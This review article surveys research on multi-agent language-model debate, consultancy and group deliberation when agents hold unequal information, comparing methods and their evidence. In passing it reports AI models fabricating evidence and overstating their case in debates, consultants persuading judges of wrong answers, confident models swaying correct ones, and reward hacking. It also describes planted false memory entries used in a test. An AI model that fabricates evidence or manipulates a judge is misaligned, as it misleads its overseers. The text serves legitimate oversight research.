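In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article that the question was about. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than without help, but all four were most accurate when they read the article themselves. A system that can give the judge the source should do that instead of staging a debate.

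The other tasks covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, and the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters giving the judge facts it lacked.

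Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. These cases are closer to an ordinary team, whose members try to be right. On the tasks with a hidden article, the consultant's own choice was correct 88% of the time, and judges did better with the consultant alone than with a debate. However, they believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Across the tasks, judges noticed far more of the informed agent's mistakes when it had an opponent, but the opponent also sometimes led them to reject the agent's correct answers.

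An opponent in a debate gives the judge evidence for the other answer and replies to the first debater's arguments. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these two contributions in debates about stories the judge could not read. A trained version of Llama 3 8B debated, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. In one condition, two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one consultant, so the judge seems to have benefited mainly from getting evidence for both answers.

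### What newer experiments have changed

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested debate on material other than fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o debaters with reference sources argued over claims about COVID-19. Half of the human judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. When a consultant argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them were still right afterwards. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among sceptics, and the lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

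In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. They had no text to read and relied on what they had learned in training. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and consultancy didn't help.

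The results for language-model judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate can help a judge even when the judge sees the whole problem. In their setup, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it is correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It did not raise the score in the other two pairings.

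In the pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier results if the judge needs the debaters for something it lacks, either a text or the ability to find an error.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that rebuttals were more useful in debates used to train a model. When the researchers weakened the judge, an extra rebuttal raised its accuracy almost to that of the stronger judge in a shorter debate.

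Competition between debaters can also do harm. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models debate whether an AI response contained a mistake. The debaters made up evidence and overstated their case. In four of six pairs, debate scored 14 to 45 points lower at detecting mistakes than the better model did alone. The paper also proves that wanting to win doesn't by itself guarantee informative debate. The debaters' messages may have no connection to the truth, and even a perfectly rational judge would then do no better than if it ignored them.

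### When only one debater has the source

In all the experiments with hidden texts, both debaters could read the text. If only one could, the result would probably depend on which answer that debater had to defend.

Suppose C has the inspection report and A doesn't. If C argues that the factory will stay closed, it can quote the refusal of the permit, and A has no evidence to counter it. The judge learns the decisive fact, so A's lack of access does no harm. If C argues that the factory will reopen, it can quote the line about the appeal and leave out the refusal. A can complain that the quotation is selective but can't show what is missing, so the judge is hardly better off than in a consultancy. In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

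In the closest experiment, by Jeong and colleagues, pairs of fact-checking debaters lost little accuracy when only one of them could search Wikipedia. But the debaters chose their own answers, so the informed one had no reason to hide anything, and the result applies only to the harmless case in the factory example.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), a formal analysis, also suggests that private information makes judging harder. It derives limits on how often a judge will err when following a well-designed rule for picking the winner. These limits are weaker when neither debater can see which arguments are available to the other.

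A debater with a worse search tool than its opponent could be at a similar disadvantage. To measure the effect of unequal access, researchers could give the story to both debaters in some runs and to only one in others. They could report accuracy separately for runs in which the informed debater defends the right answer and runs in which it defends the wrong one, since averaging the two would hide the effect.

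### Why groups without a judge are different

In a judged debate, one side always argues for the right answer, whereas in a hidden profile task, possibly no agent does. In the evacuation task, for example, all four agents may begin by rejecting North Hill, and then nobody looks for evidence in its favour. Debaters also each have the whole text, so unlike the agents in a hidden profile task, they don't have to pool their facts first.

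The judges in the story experiments also had little reason to favour either answer at the start. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In a group that votes, by contrast, the voters have already formed a view from their own documents, and an agent with the decisive document may face several opponents instead of one.

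Agents that have to agree may also stop challenging each other. When Chen and colleagues told their pairs to seek consensus, stronger agents gave up correct judgements to match weaker partners. Judges on a panel can do the same. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, when all the judges on a panel were alike, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true on mixed panels.

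A lead agent that reads its subagents' reports resembles a judge. But if each subagent has searched a different part of the web, none can tell whether another has left something out, so the lead agent is in effect listening to several consultants. Unlike consultants with an assigned answer, the subagents are trying to be right, but the results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that the lead agent will still find it hard to notice when one of them is wrong.

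## Methods for equalising what agents know and when they know it

A lead agent could check its subagents' reports more easily if every agent could open the same documents. Designers can also equalise when agents see each other's answers, how often each one speaks and how much each source counts. Researchers developed most of these remedies to make debates more accurate or faster, so few of the tests gave one agent evidence that the others lacked.

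### A common pool of documents

A common pool gives every agent access to the same search results, which a program collects once. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) built an early version, called MADKE, in *Learning to Break*. For each question, MADKE collects five Wikipedia passages and short descriptions of five Google results. Before each turn, every agent picks up to three items from this pool that it thinks will help. The agents first answer alone, then read each other's answers and revise. The debate ends when a judge finds that they agree, or after three rounds.

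Pairs of agents debated 500 questions from each of five datasets. With Qwen1.5-72B, the document pool raised average accuracy by 8.1 points over the same debate without documents. Google results alone added 6.8 points, and Wikipedia alone added 2.7. The pairs averaged 65.6%, compared with 59.6% for a single agent that read everything in the pool.

This shows that documents help, but not that it helps to give all agents the same ones. Testing that would have required a comparison with agents that each searched privately. The researchers blame the errors of ordinary debate on "cognitive islands", meaning differences in what agents know. But the Qwen agents ended in agreement on 98% of questions without documents and 96% with the pool. With the pool, they agreed on the right answer more often, 65% of the time compared with 57%. Both agents were copies of one model, so the pool may mainly have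 filled gaps they had in common.

MADKE used more output tokens than a single agent but 27.5% fewer than ordinary debate, because the judge ended many debates early. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained little from the pool. The quality of the documents also mattered. On medical questions, textbook passages lowered the accuracy of a single Qwen1.5-72B agent from 65.9% to 52.4%. The debating pair could ignore unhelpful passages, and its accuracy was 70.9% with documents and 67.1% without them.

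But letting agents choose documents from the pool can make their information unequal again. From the second round on, each agent sees its previous answer when it chooses. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a wrong answer picked both a document related to that answer and the document that corrected it. Another agent might have picked only the related document and missed the correction.

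A shared pool can also grow during the debate. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), a system for checking facts in long texts, agents speak in a fixed order and can search before they speak. They cannot repeat an earlier query, and their search results go into the pool for everyone. Later speakers in a round therefore see more than earlier ones. In one mode, an agent searches only if it rates its confidence below a threshold, so an agent that is confidently wrong would not search.

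*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a biomedical question-answering competition, comes closer to an equal search budget. Every agent starts with three documents drawn at random from the same search results. After each round, it keeps the ones it finds useful and gets random replacements for the rest. An agent that keeps all three gets a fourth, so the least selective agents end up with the most documents. The model that writes the final answer reads a summary of the debate and the full set of context documents, which limits the harm if an agent discards something useful.

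Giving agents an equal number of searches doesn't guarantee them equal information. If a regulator's register requires a login, agents without one can each run a hundred searches and still not find an inspection report held there. Equalising the number of searches would help more when agents have the same tools but some stop searching early.

### Passing contradictions on to the agents

When entries in a shared store of facts contradict each other, many memory systems keep only one, often the newest, and the agents never learn about the conflict. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do better when they see the conflicting entries.

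DebateGraph is a shared memory that records who wrote each fact and when. Three agents running on gpt-oss-120b spent two rounds debating questions about long conversations, and a judge then gave the final answer. For each of 122 questions, the researchers added a false entry that contradicted the right answer and was dated 30 days after the true one. In one condition, the memory passed on only the claim it ranked highest. In the other, it passed on all the competing claims, along with who wrote each one and how much support it had.

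The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing on the contradictions raised F1 from 0.116 to 0.456, a gain of 0.340 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.267 to 0.414. The false entry determined the answer to 7 questions, down from 22. The agents used about the same number of tokens in both conditions.

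The 0.340 comes from a second run. In the first, the memory considered at most 40 facts per question, and these included the false entry for only 12 of the 51 affected questions. The gain on those 51 was 0.084. Khan and colleagues then raised the limit to 200. The change was sensible, because agents can't weigh a contradiction they never receive, but the researchers made it after seeing the first result.

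The comparison also depends on how the memory ranks claims. It favours newer entries, and every false entry had a later date, so a memory that passed on only one claim would tend to pass on the false one. A better ranking might have lost less. In a repeat with Wikipedia paragraphs, passing on contradictions gained 0.111 on the questions where a contradiction reached the agents, but the gain over all questions could be due to chance. Giving the agents the whole conversation was more accurate than any version of the memory but used about 13 times as many tokens.

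All three agents saw the same entries, so the experiment tests how a group should handle conflicting sources once its members have equal access. In the factory example, a memory that kept only the newest claim might store the content farm's claim of approval and delete the regulator's refusal.

In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), agents with different perspectives criticise each other's accounts, and if no account survives, the system reports the disagreement. The demonstration used three perspectives and four queries, and the paper acknowledges that simpler rules could have produced the same results at that scale.

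### Revealing first answers together

Giving agents the same documents doesn't remove the advantage of speaking first. One remedy is to have every agent write its first answer alone and then reveal all the answers at once. Zhang and colleagues describe this as one of three procedures from an earlier system, ChatEval. In the other two, agents either speak one by one or answer simultaneously and then read a summary by another model. Motger and colleagues cite a study in which simultaneous answers made agents less dependent on each other while preserving their diversity. They also list hybrids that alternate between simultaneous and sequential phases.

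In the shared-channel version of the factory example, the group's answer depended on how quickly the register responded. Suppose the agents instead wait to share their estimates until all three have one. A and B then reveal 80% and C reveals 17%, whether the register is fast or slow. If each agent makes the same mistake as before and multiplies everyone's odds together, all three get odds of 4 × 4 × 1/5, or 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. The group is still wrong, but its answer no longer depends on the register's speed. To get the answer right, the agents also have to say which documents they read.

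Order still has some effect, because agents read the revealed answers in a list, and Zhang and colleagues found that the list's order affects accuracy. A system could shuffle the list separately for each agent. A summary could replace the list, but the model writing it might omit the only mention of the permit refusal.

Agents that have to speak in turn can rotate who goes first. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a competitive debate system in which the side supporting the motion opens the rebuttals and the opposing side opens the closing statements. In a group discussion, rotation comes too late to keep the first answers independent, because by the second round every agent has already read what the first speaker wrote.

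Rotating the speaking order from one question to the next spreads the advantage evenly between agents, but each answer still favours whoever opened that discussion. To balance the positions on a single question, a group would have to run the debate several times from the start. With three agents, three runs put each agent in every position once, but take three times as much computation. Xu and colleagues used less computation and recovered most of the accuracy lost when the strong agent spoke late by telling that agent to be disagreeable, but designers can do this only if they know in advance which agent is strong.

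### Waiting for everyone or for enough agents

Requiring simultaneous answers makes a group wait for its slowest member. Suppose A answers after 2 seconds, B after 3 and C after 20. A group that waits for everyone needs 20 seconds per round, while one that stops at two matching answers may need only 3. Stopping early probably does little harm if all three have the same documents. But if C is slow because it alone is waiting for the inspection report, stopping early saves 17 seconds at the risk of a wrong conclusion, because the group never sees the deciding fact.

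Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured such delays for GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives seconds per round.

| Questions | Fastest model | Median | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 5.8 | 29.4 | 370.6 |

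The slowest model varied from round to round. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%, so removing one slow model would not solve the problem.

The Aegean system stops when enough agents have agreed for long enough. By default, two of three agents must give the same answer in two consecutive rounds. In one example, the agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, two of them answer 13, which is correct, so the count starts again and the group needs another round to confirm 13. Once the group has settled, Aegean cancels any agents still working.

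With GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aegean cut the average time for a school mathematics problem from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds, and for an olympiad problem from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds. Accuracy fell slightly, from 98% to 97% on school mathematics and from 49.5% to 47% on olympiad problems. The comparison system waited for every agent and used a fixed limit on rounds, so Aegean saved part of that time by running fewer rounds.

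Groups also did better when their agreement had to last two rounds, getting about 98% of school problems right, compared with 85% when they stopped at the first agreement. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy. In groups of five open models working on olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five matching answers were required.

Every agent received the same problem, so we can learn little from these results about a slow agent with private evidence. Requiring agreement to last wouldn't protect the factory group either, because A and B agree after 3 seconds and can confirm their answer after 6, 14 seconds before C's report arrives.

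Ruan and colleagues prove that the group's answers never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that an agent that has read several solutions will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their own data contradict this assumption. Llama-3.1-8B's score on competition problems rose from 3% to 54.4% after it read solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 70%, so Llama sometimes read a right answer and still got the problem wrong. Pitre and colleagues also found that groups often overruled a correct minority.

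A group could wait for sources rather than answers, and finish once every assigned source has arrived or failed to load. This rule would give C its 20 seconds but wouldn't hold the group up for an agent only rereading the press release. The group could still give a provisional answer after 3 seconds, provided the user knows it may change.

### Choosing who speaks next

Even when every agent has had time to read its documents, the group may spend its discussion repeating facts that every agent already knows. Li and colleagues greatly reduced this problem with forced disclosure and their two-stage exchange. Babu and colleagues built Consilience, a system that chooses after each message what kind of contribution the group needs and which agent should make it.

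To do this, it asks every agent for a probability for each option and measures the state of the discussion. Its measure of disagreement is

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ JSD(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *p̄*),

where *N* is the number of agents, *p*<sub>i</sub> is one agent's set of probabilities and *p̄* is the group's average. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. In the access example, A and B say 80%, C says 17% and the average is 59%. C's divergence from the average is 3.7 times as large as A's or B's, so C stands out as the agent whose view most needs explaining.

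*Redundancy* measures how much the latest message repeats earlier ones, based on shared words and a language model's judgement. *Evidence gain* is a model's estimate of how much new, relevant information the message adds. Both run from 0 to 1. Consilience also tracks the group's uncertainty and the length of the discussion. It flags premature consensus if the leading option averages more than 70% early in the discussion and the latest message's evidence gain is below 0.30.

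It then picks one of four interventions.

| Intervention | What the agent has to do | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Give evidence for or against the leading option | The agent that disagrees most |
| Clarify | Explain the evidence behind its view | The agent that disagrees most |
| Seek evidence | Share one new fact that matters to the decision | The agent that has spoken least |
| Route | Give one short piece of evidence and, if possible, say which option it supports or rules out | The agent that has spoken least |

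The simplest version uses fixed rules to choose the intervention. The rules select a challenge when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak, clarification when disagreement is high, and new evidence when messages become repetitive. In all other cases, they select the Route intervention. Other versions use a small neural network or a language model instead of fixed rules.

How little an agent has spoken is only a rough guide to whether it holds unshared evidence, since a quiet agent may have nothing to add and a talkative one may never have mentioned its private fact. Still, these turns seem useful. Across the versions, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points without Route, 3.8 without Seek evidence and 1.2 without Challenge. Removing Clarify made no difference on average.

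### How much Consilience improves

On HiddenBench, the rule-based version averaged 0.83 accuracy across 12 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Round-robin discussion averaged 0.26, and fully informed agents averaged about 0.70.

The fully informed agents answered without discussion, whereas Consilience's agents could work through the facts over several messages. A fairer test would let fully informed agents hold the same guided discussion. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, even agents in a round-robin discussion scored higher than fully informed agents, 49.8% to 36.6%, so a single reading of all the facts was a low benchmark for those tasks. The best version of Consilience reached 66.8% on them.

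The 0.83 and the 0.26 also seem to come from different sets of tasks. HiddenBench has 65 tasks, but Consilience's scores in this comparison are all multiples of 1/45, perhaps because the researchers set 20 tasks aside. In a separate comparison that covers 15 models and appears to use all 65 tasks, the rule-based version scored 0.843, compared with 0.285 for round-robin discussion and 0.731 for full information. The large gain therefore doesn't depend on the choice of tasks.

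The result may depend a good deal on the instructions, however. In its ordinary discussions, HiddenBench doesn't tell agents that others hold different facts. Consilience's prompts show each agent which facts only it can see, and ask it to share relevant evidence and say whether that evidence rules out an option. If the round-robin groups had HiddenBench's original instructions, the comparison measures the effect of these hints as well as the choice of speaker. In a test with Qwen3-8B, Consilience's method of choosing speakers had little advantage over taking turns.

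The researchers also assigned four different models to the same four positions in the group and rotated them, which changed which model held which private facts. This is similar to the test for bias that redistributes the same documents among the agents. The accuracy of the rule-based version ranged from 87.9% to 96.6%, which suggests that who holds a fact may still matter, but the difference is only five of 58 tasks, so chance could explain it.

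### What the guarantee covers

Consilience also has a statistical guarantee. At each turn, the system tries every available intervention, records how the agents' probabilities would change, and keeps only one of the resulting messages. It scores each outcome with a formula that rewards new evidence and penalises uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature consensus. An intervention's *regret* is how far its score falls below the best score available at that turn.

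The researchers record the regret of the system's choices at the same turn in *n* earlier discussions. For an error rate *α*, they set a threshold at the *k*-th smallest of these values, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 19 earlier discussions and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 18. If the new discussion comes from the same process as the earlier ones, the regret of the system's first choice will stay within the threshold at least 90% of the time. If the regret exceeds the threshold, the system switches to the intervention with the lowest regret.

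This guarantee limits the regret of one step but doesn't cover how often the final answer is right. A group can become certain, agree and stop repeating itself while being wrong. The guarantee also applies to each turn separately, so with ten turns at 90% each, every discussion could include one first choice that exceeds the threshold. Switching interventions may also make later turns unlike those in the earlier discussions, in which case the guarantee might no longer hold.

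Trying out interventions takes a lot of computation. With four agents and four interventions, the system generates four messages and sixteen sets of probabilities for each message it adds to the discussion. Its length penalty applies only to the words that end up in the transcript.

### Counting each source once

Agents that share their evidence still have to avoid counting the same document more than once. If each agent lists its documents and how strongly each document favours an answer, a program can merge the lists, remove duplicates and add up the log-odds. In the access example, the merged list contains each of the three documents once and gives the full-information answer of 17%, whereas multiplying the agents' final odds gives 76%.

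The method needs a reliable way to recognise the same source in different words, and Metales and colleagues found that rewritten copies are hard to detect. It also can't handle facts that are informative only in combination, such as those about the two trucks. It doesn't distinguish good sources from bad ones.

"Source" must also refer to where information originated, not who published it. For example, two inspections by the same regulator a year apart are separate evidence. Shao and colleagues found that models told to count each source once ignored useful reports whose errors were independent.

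The support for this method comes mainly from arithmetic and from tests on single models, such as the one in which Metales and colleagues removed linked copies before phi4 read the news. DebateGraph used provenance in other ways, two of which lowered F1. A filter that scored new claims on both their writer's record and their fit with what the memory already held lowered it by 0.075. All the false entries named things already in the memory, compared with 53% of the right answers, so a false claim could seem more plausible than a new true one. Giving provenance information to the component that chose how to search lowered F1 by 0.096.

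Neither feature removed duplicates, so these results aren't evidence against removing them. They suggest that a writer's record and a claim's fit with existing entries are poor signs of truth. In the condition that worked, the agents saw who had written each claim and judged the conflict themselves.

Many systems rely on agents' confidence instead, since that requires no record of sources. *CortexDebate* (2025) describes an earlier debate method in which each agent passes on a confidence score along with its answer. Agents can be overconfident, and even accurate scores don't show which facts the agents share. Such scores therefore couldn't have corrected the error in the earlier example with one shared fact and three private ones.

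Agreement between confident agents doesn't solve the problem either. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) points out that a majority may share a misconception, so its method shows agents past cases in which a similar majority was wrong. Those cases could make A and B less sure of themselves, but they would still need the inspection report to learn why the factory is likely to stay closed.

An agent's reported confidence does less harm when it only helps to decide who speaks. Babu and colleagues don't assume that the probabilities their agents report are accurate. If a probability is misleading, the wrong agent may get a turn, but the others can still judge that agent's evidence.

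| What is unequal | Method | What researchers tested | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to documents | Common pool | MADKE against the same debate without documents | Good for the value of documents, weak for the value of equal access |
| Access to documents | Equal search budgets | The procedure in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* comes closest | Very weak, since equal budgets can leave the same sources out of reach |
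| Knowledge of contradictions | Passing on all competing claims | DebateGraph, on 122 questions with planted false entries | Fairly strong, but with one model and a revised retrieval limit |
| Speaking order | Revealing first answers together | One study that Motger and colleagues cite | Weak for agents with different documents |
| Speaking order | Rotating speakers | Experiments on whether order matters | Indirect |
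| Speed | Stopping when enough agents agree | Aegean, on problems that every agent could see | Strong for time saved, uninformative about late private evidence |
| Airtime | Two-stage exchange | Li and colleagues, on 18 hidden-profile tasks with three models | Fairly strong on these tasks |
| Airtime | Choosing the intervention and the speaker | Consilience, on hidden-profile tasks with up to 15 models | Strong for the whole system, weak for the choice of speaker |
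| Weight of repeated sources | Counting each source once | Removal of linked copies before a single model reads them | Moderate for single models, indirect for groups |

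## When equal inputs make the group worse

Giving agents the same documents makes their knowledge more equal, but it can also lead them to make similar mistakes. If five agents misread the same page in the same way, their agreement is little more evidence than one agent's opinion. Some researchers therefore give agents different documents.

### Why shared mistakes don't average out

Suppose *n* agents each estimate a number and the group takes the average. If each agent's error has variance *s*², and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the error of the average has variance

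*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With five agents, the variance is 0.84*s*² if *r* is 0.8, equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. If *r* is 0.2, it is 0.36*s*², equivalent to about 2.8. Adding more agents barely helps, because the variance never falls below *rs*². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same kind of lower bound for votes.

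An agent that reads only some of the documents will usually make larger errors. But if dividing the documents lowers *r* from 0.8 to 0.2, the group's average becomes more accurate as long as each agent's error variance grows by a factor of less than about 2.3 (0.84/0.36).

The result depends heavily on how far *r* falls. Copies of one model still share their training when the documents are divided among them, so *r* may fall only slightly. If it fell only from 0.8 to 0.77, a 3% rise in each agent's variance would cancel the benefit.

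The formula also leaves out bias, meaning errors that all the agents make in the same direction, which averaging doesn't reduce. In a hidden profile, dividing the facts creates this bias because the shared facts point everyone to the same wrong option.

Agents that used evidence perfectly would gain nothing from seeing less of it. The argument for dividing documents therefore depends on agents reading imperfectly, for example by overlooking a figure in a long set of documents.

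### How alike the mistakes are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of this comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models' errors seem unusually correlated. The models had no retrieved documents, so dividing documents among them could not have removed this correlation.

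*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,189 questions about past events, giving all three identical search results. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. A confidence-weighted vote was right 83.43% of the time, barely better than the best single model (82.42%), and debate lowered accuracy to about 76%. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones. But when all three models independently gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.87% of the time.

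Larger groups can have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

More accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or architecture. A designer could instead choose models that differ from one another. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to weight 15 models gave more weight to those whose errors were most independent, and a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight.

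### InfoDelphi

InfoDelphi, the forecasting system that Li, Tao and colleagues built, ranks documents by how well their words match the question. It gives the top half to all three agents and divides the rest among them in turn. With 30 documents, each agent reads 15 shared ones and 5 private ones.

Each agent first makes a forecast alone and explains it. In the second round, it reads the others' forecasts and reasons before revising its own. The system then combines the forecasts, giving more weight to extreme ones.

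The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini on the 375 Polymarket questions. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
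| 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| Documents divided at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Plain average of forecasts | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| No discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Discussion without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Ordinary debate, all documents shared | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Single agent, no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Single agent, all documents | 0.216 | 69.9% |

Sharing all the documents worsened the Brier score by 0.015, just over half of the 0.028 improvement from discussion. Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that discussion is useful because the agents have different information.

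The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Over three runs, InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.178 therefore came from a good run, and the average is only 0.004 better than the single score for fully shared documents. InfoDelphi beat ordinary debate by a statistically significant margin, but the two methods also combine forecasts differently. When both used a plain average, InfoDelphi scored 0.196 and debate scored 0.202.

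Agents converged about as much when the system divided the documents at random as when they shared all of them. In both cases, discussion reduced the variance between their forecasts by 90% to 92%. When the system divided the documents by relevance, the reduction was 73%.

The paper's theoretical model treats each agent's error as a mix of a shared part and a private part. If half the evidence is public and both parts have equal variance, the correlation between agents' errors falls from 1 to 0.5. But under the same assumptions, each agent's error variance also halves, which implies that agents become more accurate by reading fewer documents. The model therefore leaves out the main drawback of dividing evidence, which is that each agent has less information to work from.

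One of the paper's examples shows how dividing documents among agents can help when an agent misreads the evidence. The question was whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a sale of MegaETH, a cryptocurrency token. A single agent with all the documents said 95%, misled by many reports of heavy demand. In the divided group, one agent said 86%, but the other two had noticed the official total of $1.39 billion and said 12% and 3%. After they explained this, the first agent dropped to 11%, and the group settled on 6%. However, one agent cited a page showing that the market had already resolved to "no", so this case tested the agents' reading more than their forecasting.

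Different documents may also contain the same evidence. On the question of whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three agents had reports of strikes in June. Each agent initially put the probability at 98%, and discussion raised the group's estimate to 99.6%. The prediction market resolved to "no", probably because its rules differed from the agents' reading of the question.

The comparison systems may also have been at a disadvantage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose agents run their own searches, which can go in quite different directions. In their version, Li, Tao and colleagues gave all ten agents the same fixed documents, which removed much of this variety.

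### The trade-off between consensus and diversity

Agents can also benefit from choosing different actions after a discussion. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025), simulated drones responded to several disasters on a grid as conditions changed. They contained 95.2% of disasters in time when they talked and then each chose where to go, compared with 67.9% when they voted and all followed the winning plan.

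The drones performed best when their choices differed moderately, and worse when they all did the same thing or hardly agreed at all. Drones with identical role instructions contained 89.2% of disasters, so different roles helped, but less than freeing the drones from the vote did.

This is poor evidence about how a group should answer a factual question. Even drones that chose at random contained 75.4%, more than those that voted, because the task rewards covering several places at once, whereas a question such as whether a factory will reopen has one answer. The result applies better to the search stage, when agents can divide up the places to look. The drones also differed mainly in their assigned roles rather than in what private documents they had. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old.

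### Other reasons to keep information unequal

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested groups of agents on DocSweep, a task whose answer is spread across more documents than one agent can read in full. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents could all open every document. When they organised themselves, they opened many of the same ones and answered correctly 20.0% of the time. When three agents each read a different part and a fourth combined their findings, accuracy rose to 93.0%. Agents can therefore all have access to every document and still be assigned different parts to read.

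Privacy is a reason to restrict which agents have permission to read a file. Every agent that reads a personnel file could repeat its contents in a message or a log. A company might therefore let a single agent read the file and pass on only the fact the group needs, though the other agents then can't check that fact against the file.

If C shares only a probability, the other agents may not learn enough. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew a product's specifications. Combining their separate probabilities that the product matched the order gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications did so in all 60. The results were the same for Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B.

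Dividing sources can also keep a false one from reaching every agent. Suppose A, B and C all have the press release, the newspaper report and the inspection report, so each gives the factory a 17% chance of reopening. If the content farm page enters a common pool and all three believe it, their estimates rise to 50%. If only A reads and believes it, B and C stay at 17%, the average is 28%, and the majority still predicts that the factory won't reopen.

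That protection may end as soon as A repeats the claim. In the test by Wan and colleagues, a false claim given to one GPT-4.1 agent usually reached the group's final output. Dividing sources also isolates true documents as well as false ones, so a designer trying to contain bad pages risks leaving the inspection report with a single agent.

### Do the results conflict?

Two findings support giving each agent more evidence. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that adding documents of different kinds made single models of 1 to 12 billion parameters more accurate, and helped more than adding copies. On HiddenBench, groups in which each agent had only some of the facts scored far below agents given all of them.

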